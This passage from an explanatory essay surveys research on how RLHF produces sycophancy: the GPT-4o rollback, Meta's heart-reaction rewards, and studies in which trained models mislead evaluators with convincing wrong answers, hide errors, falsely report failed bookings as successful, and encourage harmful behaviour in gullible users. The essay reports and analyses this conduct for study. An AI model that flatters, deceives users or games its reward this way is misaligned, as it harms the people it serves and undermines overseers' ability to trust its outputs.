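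The improvement shows that the reward model had some information about accuracy that did not determine its scores on ordinary prompts. It does not quite show that the model had learned to reward truthful answers regardless of what the user wants. A request for honesty is also a stated preference, so a reward model that had learned to favour whatever the user seems to want would score honest answers higher when the prompt includes such a request.

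Optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. Stronger best-of-$n$ selection against Claude 2's reward model made feedback on arguments more sycophantic, but the selected answers less often gave in to users' wrong suggestions or repeated users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, sycophantic feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining or supervised training must have contributed.

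### How a prompt identifies its writer

People often reveal their opinions in prompts, so a policy can fit its answers to individual users even though the reward model has no information about the rater. In one of Sharma and colleagues' examples, Claude 2 commented twice on an argument that the sun looks white from space. It called the argument strong and logically sound when the user said they liked it, but found a flawed premise when the user said they disliked it. In tests on five assistants from 2023, accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

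One reward model can produce both comments if it gives extra reward for agreeing with whoever wrote the prompt. Raters with opposite politics can all favour such agreement. In the small model from the first section, their political opinions are part of the personal biases $b_i$, which largely cancel when their ratings are pooled, but this preference is part of the shared error $c$, which does not cancel. The result resembles personalisation, although the training data contain no separate reward for each person.

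Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive reply kinder, even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may prefer replies that match their own opinions. In the second case, it matters a great deal whether the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies.

Suppose opinion on some question divides evenly, and raters choose the reply that matches their own opinion 70% of the time. If users rate replies to their own prompts, the reply that agrees with the user wins 70% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.85 higher than the other reply's. If a randomly chosen person does the rating instead, the agreeing reply wins half the time and gains no advantage. Using independent raters helps less when most people share the mistake. If 80% of them hold the user's false belief,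 the agreeing reply still wins 62% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.49 higher.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people rate their own conversations, but they have not tested this. In HH-RLHF, the workers wrote the prompts and chose between the replies, so the regression cannot separate a preference for kindness from a preference for being agreed with. The misconception experiment used independent workers, so loyalty to their own prompts cannot explain the result. But some workers may have already held the misconception, and others may have been persuaded by the paragraph.

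### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

Optimisation amplifies a slight preference for agreement, just as it amplified InstructGPT's narrow majorities. If agreeing replies win 52% of comparisons and the reference model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, the exact solution with InstructGPT's $\beta$ agrees with it 93% of the time.

Real rewards vary within each group of replies, and Shapira and colleagues work out the general case. Let $p$ be the reference model's chance of agreeing on a given prompt. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing replies and $m_0$ the same average over its correcting replies. Training then changes the chance of agreement by

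$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

(Their paper writes $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty weight; the formula here uses $\beta$ as above.) Agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If the reference model never agrees with the false claim, $p$ is zero and there is no agreement for optimisation to amplify.

Under weak optimisation, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, a few very high-scoring replies can matter more than the averages. Suppose every correcting reply scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If a policy starts by agreeing 50% of the time, training with $\beta = 2$ lowers that to 45%, but training with $\beta = 0.5$ raises it to 85%. A developer who tested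 only the weakly optimised policy would conclude that training had reduced sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also show that if raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing replies have the higher average reward exactly when the log-odds of their beating correcting replies are positive on average. Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided votes, so the type of reply with the higher average reward can still lose most pairs. For example, if agreement wins 55% of the votes on nine pairs and 5% on a tenth, correction has the higher average reward.

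To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ selection made the final answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. This may help explain why optimisation had mixed effects in the 2023 study.

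The experiment is good evidence that the reward gap predicts what optimisation will do, but it does not show where the gap came from. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a feature of human preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Their theory supports this only because it assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. The public reward models had neither, and nobody asked the original raters to judge the same replies.

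Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents training from adding sycophancy is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$ when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, and zero otherwise. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, this is 0.86, which brings agreement back from 85% to the original 50%. The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the reference model already had, and it requires a reliable way to detect endorsement and to know which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with it, but Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score during best-of-$n$ selection.

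### Answers that became harder to check

Raters can also reward wrong answers when the user has expressed no opinion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF training makes mistakes harder for people to find in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what evaluators approved with what was correct.

In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. The team trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's untimed evaluations of such arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to the public's votes on Chatbot Arena.

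The programming task did not use a learned reward model because the team had too few human evaluations to train one. The team observed that people checking programs typically wrote two or three simple tests, so it set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one evaluator and another, and higher than the 0.49 between correctness and the verdicts.

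Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged answers that the models gave before and after PPO training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The last column of the table covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
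|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, and with the Chatbot Arena reward it fell by 1.8 points. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading and 18.3 on programming, though the paper's summary writes these figures as percentages. The relative increase was about 60% in both cases.

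On the reading task, the trained model invented or selected evidence more convincingly, argued consistently for one answer and made subtler reasoning errors. Its programs had fewer of the obvious bugs that people look for first, but they were harder to read. This made evaluators more inclined to run their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

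The diagnostic from the first section points to the human signal. New judges approved of the trained models' answers more often, but accuracy, measured against answer keys from people without time limits, did not improve to match. Depending on the reward, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, so a vote among them would not have restored the original accuracy. When the team rewarded correctness itself, performance improved and the remaining mistakes misled people far less often. The increase in evaluator errors therefore came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning as such.

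The tasks differ in how far their results extend to RLHF in general. The programming reward imitated human checking but used no human judgements, so it involved no pooling across raters. The programming result shows that training against a weak check produces work that gets past people who use the same kind of check. The reading task used real reward models, but evaluators had only three minutes for a passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with more time might have resisted the trained model's arguments better, which the team lists as a question for later work.

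### When looking good costs something

These results also fit the theory of Lang and colleagues, in which raters who see only part of what happened reward what looks good. The theory covers deceptive inflation, as with the robot hand, and a milder failure called overjustification, in which a policy does worse work to reassure the rater.

Suppose an assistant installs software, and the rater sees only what appears on the screen. The assistant can work in three ways, and the numbers in this example are invented.

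| Method | Installation works | Chance of success, in the rater's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work quietly | 90% | 60% |
| Spend time on a detailed log | 80% | 80% |
| Hide the error messages | 50% | 85% |

RLHF favours hiding the errors, because the rater's estimate is highest there, and that estimate is too high. If developers make hiding impossible, RLHF favours the detailed log, although working quietly succeeds more often, because the rater estimates the log's success exactly but underestimates that of working quietly. Lang and colleagues prove that in their setting, any learned policy worse than the best one shows at least one of these two faults.

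### Ratings after the outcome

If raters judge too early or see too little, developers can change what they see before they rate. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise customers. The chatbot knows the features of three products, and the customer can learn about them only by asking. The customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example. Feedback normally comes at the end of the conversation, when the customer still believes whatever the chatbot claimed. In the new method, the rating comes after a language model has simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the customer's requirement.

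The simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot promised, so raising the customer's hopes with a false promise no longer raises the rating. In one example, none of three televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

The team then had 200 people each use one of two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning how their purchase turned out. Usefulness was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

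| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome of each purchase was known, the two chatbots had nearly identical ratings, although one left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Pooling any number of those ratings would not have distinguished the chatbots, but adding one fact about each purchase did.

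The comparison favoured hindsight in some ways. The training feedback came from a larger Llama model that played the customer, and people took part only in the final test. The outcome was also a product feature that the simulator could look up in a table. If the simulator had learned a popular medical myth, it might report that the user had recovered, and the hindsight rating would then reward the same wrong answer. For advice whose effects take years or can't be observed, developers would have to trust the simulation without a way to check it.

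Still, the result is evidence that human approval does not always drift away from human interests under optimisation. Wen's policies trained on correctness and Liang's trained on outcomes both improved when the training signal contained the missing information. On a separate test of sycophancy, hindsight training reduced the rate from 68.5% for the original Llama model to 66.7%, while training on immediate ratings raised it to 70.0%. Both changes were small, and the training used only shopping conversations.

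### Sycophancy in newer models

The assistants tested in 2023 are out of date, but the behaviour has persisted. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five open families at successive stages of training. The pretrained models largely did not drop a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

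This means that one form of sycophancy develops after pretraining. It does not by itself show that the reward model or the raters caused it, because the later stages include supervised training on example conversations as well as preference training. Yao and colleagues also find a form with a different origin, which fits the earlier observation that Claude 2 was sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began.

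Changing an answer under pressure is not always a fault, since a user who objects may have relevant information. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways researchers have measured sycophancy and criticises the research for not examining how people perceive the responses.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports that, across 11 models, the assistants endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including actions that involved deception or harm. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases where the human consensus was against the writer. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict.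 Participants still trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, so a developer who asked them which model was better would have collected labels that favoured sycophancy.

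## GPT-4o and training on users' own feedback

Chatbot companies can collect this kind of approval for free because users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI used those clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people. OpenAI's two posts about the episode describe training with several reward signals, whereas the standard pipeline has one reward model.

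### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company watched early usage over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

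Before the release, the model had generally done well in offline tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which tracked a small number of users' clicks, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when test results are good.

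The A/B test is similar to the first check described at the start, in which new raters from the same pool judge the trained policy. New users approved of the model, so any signal that predicted users' approval was probably about right. The expert testers were better informed because they knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, and some of them had doubts. This suggests that the problem was more in what users approve of when they first try a model than in how well the signal predicted their approval. But OpenAI published no figures from the test, so the evidence is weak.

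### What OpenAI knows and what it infers

OpenAI knew first-hand what it had changed in the GPT-4o update. The update combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data and changes to the use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The update also added a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

OpenAI is more tentative about how these changes produced flattery. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither post reports results for a version trained without the new signal, the comparison that would best show how much user feedback mattered.

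The earlier and shorter post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much attention to "short-term feedback". (A thread on the company's forum, also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dates the post to 29 April.) The post also says OpenAI already used clicks to teach its models, while the second post describes an additional signal. Both can be true if the earlier use was smaller or took another form, but the posts don't explain the difference.

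The account is at least arithmetically plausible. Suppose the total reward is the primary score plus $w$ times a predicted-approval score. In an invented example, a reply that corrects the user has a primary score of 1 and an approval score of 0, while a flattering reply has a primary score of 0 and an approval score of 2.

| Change | Correcting reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None ($w = 0$) | 1 | 0 |
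| Add the clicks with $w = 0.4$ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Add memory, so that tailored flattery has an approval score of 3, with $w = 0$ | 1 | 0 |
| Add both | 1 | 1.2 |

Either change alone leaves the correction ahead, so a developer who tested them separately would see no reversal. Together they put the flattery ahead by 0.2. If the reference model writes the two replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy with the clicks alone gives the correction 7.4 times as often as the flattery. With both changes, that ratio is reversed. The primary score is still higher for the correction by the same margin as before, and the approval score may predict users' feedback perfectly. The reversal depends on the developer's choice of $w$ as well as on users rewarding flattery, since the same clicks with a weight of 0.3 would not have changed the order.

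The reward signals may not fully explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI first fine-tunes on example responses written by people or existing models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy in SmolLM3, a small open model, after supervised fine-tuning and again after the preference training that followed. Its score for validating the user fell from 80.9% to 75.6%, while its score for accepting the user's framing of a question rose from 91.3% to 94.7%. Supervised training can therefore account for much of a model's sycophancy, and later preference training can reduce some forms of it while increasing others.

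### Heart reactions at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta and includes the reward weights, which OpenAI's account omits. Researchers there trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against three reward models. One predicted expert raters' judgements of helpfulness, another predicted their judgements of safety, and the third predicted whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction.

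Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team built a training set of a million messages with that share raised to 10%. It then trained a classifier to predict hearts from the conversation and the response. The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to users coming back. Among new users, a heart rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week.

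In policy training, the team kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. They then tested the three resulting models on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the weights mainly determined how training was divided among the reward models. At the highest hearts weight, helpfulness kept its weight of 0.7, but its share of the total fell from 70% to 54%. OpenAI suspects this kind of dilution weakened its primary signal, but here the researchers changed one weight at a time and could see the effect. The live test covered at least a million prompts for each model, but hearts are so rare that the 9.7% increase has a 95% confidence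 interval from about 0.7% to 19%. The 28% increase is much more certain.

Training on hearts seems to have involved two different errors. The trained models became more cheerful and users did send more hearts, as the reward model had predicted. Across ten earlier model versions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the live heart rate. If a bubbly tone is a poor goal, the fault is in the users' feedback rather than in the reward model. The models' excessive goodbyes look more like a reward-model error. Users often send a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily optimised model then said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. It is hard to believe that people wanted this, although Han and colleagues do not report how many hearts those messages received.

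The heart predictor was also poor at telling factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave proper refusals low scores. The researchers left the clicks mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to correct for the low refusal scores. In its first post, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might avoid some of these faults, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

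### Training on one simulated user's rating at a time

A user who gives a heart or a thumbs-up is rating a response in their own conversation, while InstructGPT's raters judged responses to other people's prompts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a policy can learn when the user is also the rater.

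Their policy was a safety-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. In each round it talked to simulated users, played by language models that also rated the conversation from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then updated the policy with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only responses marked good or bad, not pairs, and began another round with the new policy. The team never fitted a reward model to pooled ratings, so each user's rating was applied directly to the responses that user had seen.

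The team built four settings with simulated users. In the first, users of a therapy chatbot described a problem such as gambling or drug use, and many wanted encouragement to continue. In the second, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and only the chatbot could see the error. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and in the fourth, they raised a political topic in a way that revealed their own view. When every user was "gameable", the researchers' term for someone who can be won over by harmful answers, the policy learned to give such answers within a few rounds. It encouraged addictions, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

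Not everyone who consults a therapy chatbot wants encouragement to relapse, so Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into a gameable group, who rewarded validation of their harmful wishes, and others, who rewarded sound advice. Before each conversation, the policy received notes about the user, including character traits, much as a chatbot with a memory feature might. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one pair of test cases, the trained model answered two nearly identical users differently because their listed traits differed.

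### How the policy can single out a minority

Two conditions make this possible. The conversation has to reveal something about the type of user, and the reward has to come from that user. A simple model with invented numbers shows why both matter. Let encouragement earn 1 more than sound advice from a gameable user and 1 less from anyone else. If $p$ is the chance, given everything in the conversation, that the user is gameable, encouragement changes the expected reward by

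$$p\cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot 1 = 2p - 1,$$

so it pays only when $p$ is above one half. With 2% of users gameable and no clue about which ones, the change is −0.96 and the policy does best by advising everyone well. Now suppose a trait appears in the notes of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the rest. When the trait is present, $p$ is

$$\frac{0.02\times 0.9}{0.02\times 0.9 + 0.98\times 0.01} \approx 0.65,$$

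and encouraging those users raises the expected reward. If the trait appeared in the notes of 10% of the other users, $p$ would be only 0.16 and it would not. A small minority is no protection, then, unless its members are hard to recognise.

The method of selecting conversations can further magnify a small group's influence. If the positive examples are the top-rated sixteenth of conversations across all users, and the 2% of users who are gameable give the highest ratings, those users could supply almost a third of the examples.

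Williams and colleagues tested whether the policy relied on words like "gullible" in the notes. Half the users in these tests were gameable. When the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. When there were no notes and the messages were written to make the two types hard to tell apart, the policy struggled to distinguish them after one message but had no trouble after a second turn. When both types opened with the same message, the policy could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

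The second condition fails when raters are independent of the user. Suppose people drawn at random judge the therapy replies, and 2% of them would approve of encouraging a relapse. The notes about the user contain no information about the rater, so encouragement has a 2% chance of approval in every conversation, and the policy gains nothing by checking the notes for signs of gullibility. Williams and colleagues make the same point about paid annotators. A policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can use only exploits that work on average across the pool.

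Pooling ratings from many people substantially protects against a model learning to target individual raters, but not against errors the raters share, such as preferring responses that agree with whoever wrote the prompt. The protection also disappears when raters judge their own conversations, as they did for HH-RLHF.

Fitting a single reward model does not provide the protection either. Meta's heart predictor did not take a user ID as input, but it did take up to ten turns of the conversation, and the person who wrote those turns also sent the heart. If gullible users tend to reward encouragement, a predictor like this can learn to score encouragement higher in conversations that resemble theirs. The policy would then pick up individual differences even though the predictor is not one of the personal reward models discussed earlier. GPT-4o's thumbs signal presumably worked in a similar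 way, since reinforcement learning needs scores for new responses that no user has clicked on. OpenAI's posts do not describe the mechanism, and neither reports that GPT-4o treated vulnerable users differently from others.

### Filters, benchmarks and the limits of simulation

Ordinary safety measures worked poorly in this experiment. Drawing up to 75% of the training data from HH-RLHF did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training, which often helped. In the booking task, however, the policy stopped falsely claiming success and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

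Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. When 2% of therapy users were gameable, the trained policy's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. Even a test on typical therapy users could easily miss the problem, because a policy that fails every gameable user and nobody else has an overall failure rate of only 2%. OpenAI's A/B test would have had the same weakness because it relied on aggregate figures.

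The simulated users are the main reason for caution. They were language models following prompts written by the researchers, and the gameable ones approved of harm because their prompts were designed to make them do so. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that always turn out well for the user. They argue that a minority of real people plausibly gives feedback like this, and that a minority is enough for targeting to arise. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary optimisation can produce targeting if such users exist and the model can recognise them. It cannot show how many such users there are, or how easily a model could recognise them from real conversations. A trial with vulnerable people could settle both questions but would be hard to justify ethically.

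### What recent systems optimise against

In its second post, OpenAI says in general terms that its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with its Model Spec, a written account of how its models should behave. Other recent publications show how developers turn such aims into scores.

The learned model of human preferences is still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was a Bradley-Terry model with 70 billion parameters, fitted to trained annotators' choices of the more engaging response. The team also built predictors of five user behaviours, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, but found the behaviour data noisy even after heavy filtering. It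 used two of the predictors, for thumbs-ups and continued conversations, to help select examples for supervised training, and described their use in reinforcement learning as an open question.

Keeping clicks out of reinforcement learning did not prevent overoptimisation. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from user traffic, well above the usual range, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal traffic. In the live test, one measure of engagement was flat and the other fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. Version 12's problem was an error in the reward model, since predicted preference rose but real engagement did not. A perfectly accurate reward model would have avoided this error but still rewarded whatever annotators found engaging.

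The same project tested whether pooling conflicting labels did any harm. Three annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained only on unanimous pairs predicted unanimous choices in new pairs 70.9% of the time, and one trained on a single randomly chosen label per pair did so 71.0% of the time. Disagreement in the training data therefore had almost no effect on accuracy where people agreed. When tested on single random labels, which include the contested pairs, trained models did hardly better than an untrained one, at 59% to 60%.

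For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs tests on the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes checking easier but leaves developers to decide what else to reward, such as style or length. People still use their judgement to write the questions, keys and tests. If the tests are weak, the policy can learn to pass them with faulty programs, as it did in Wen's experiment.

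Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so many recent methods use rubrics, lists of written criteria that a language model marks one by one. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the score for a report $y$ is

$$R_{\text{rubric}}(y) = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, s_r(y)}{\sum_r w_r},$$

where $s_r(y)$ is the judge's mark on criterion $r$ and $w_r$ is the criterion's weight. If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and a report meets the first and last, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The method then adds smaller rewards for the right format, good citations and enough use of search tools, so even this fairly narrow task has four signals.

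A rubric makes the standard visible, but a policy can still exploit it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when a stronger model did the marking. If a weak judge misreads the criteria, the problem resembles a reward-model error, and a better judge should reduce it. If a good judge applies the criteria and the answers still get worse, it is more likely that the rubric itself leaves out something that matters.

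Rubrics don't necessarily remove raters from training either. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another uses it to choose between two responses. Training rewards both models when the choice matches a recorded preference. If most of the recorded preferences favour flattery, the first model can learn to write criteria that favour it too, though people could at least read those criteria.

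The remaining kind of signal is AI feedback guided by written principles. In Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI method, a language model compares pairs of responses using a short list of principles, and developers fit a preference model to its choices. OpenAI may do something related, since its reward questions include whether responses follow the Model Spec, but it is unclear from the post whether people or models judge this.

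| Signal | Source of the score | Whose judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward model | Network fitted to comparisons | Raters, and the developers who selected and instructed them |
| User reactions | Network that predicts clicks | Users who chose to react, each judging their own conversation |
| Checked answer | Program with a key or tests | Whoever wrote the key or tests |
| Rubric | Language model marking each criterion | Whoever wrote and weighted the criteria, and those whose data shaped the judge |
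| AI feedback from principles | Language model comparing responses | Authors of the principles, and those whose data shaped the judge |

Developers increasingly combine several sources of reward. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes several methods that combine a model's judgement with automatic checks, and cites recent technical reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that large-scale training uses rubrics, model-written judgements and programmed rewards. Developers choose how much weight each source gets, and that judgement doesn't come from raters.

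Companies also tend not to publish the weights. Han and colleagues give theirs but remove the absolute numbers from their chart of heart-reaction rates. OpenAI's posts do not include a full list of the signals used to train GPT-4o, their weights, whose labels the primary signal was fitted to, or how much the thumbs data changed any score. Outside researchers would need the separate scores for the April model's responses, and new users' ratings of the same responses, to find out whether its flattery came from mispredicted clicks, the clicks themselves or their weight.
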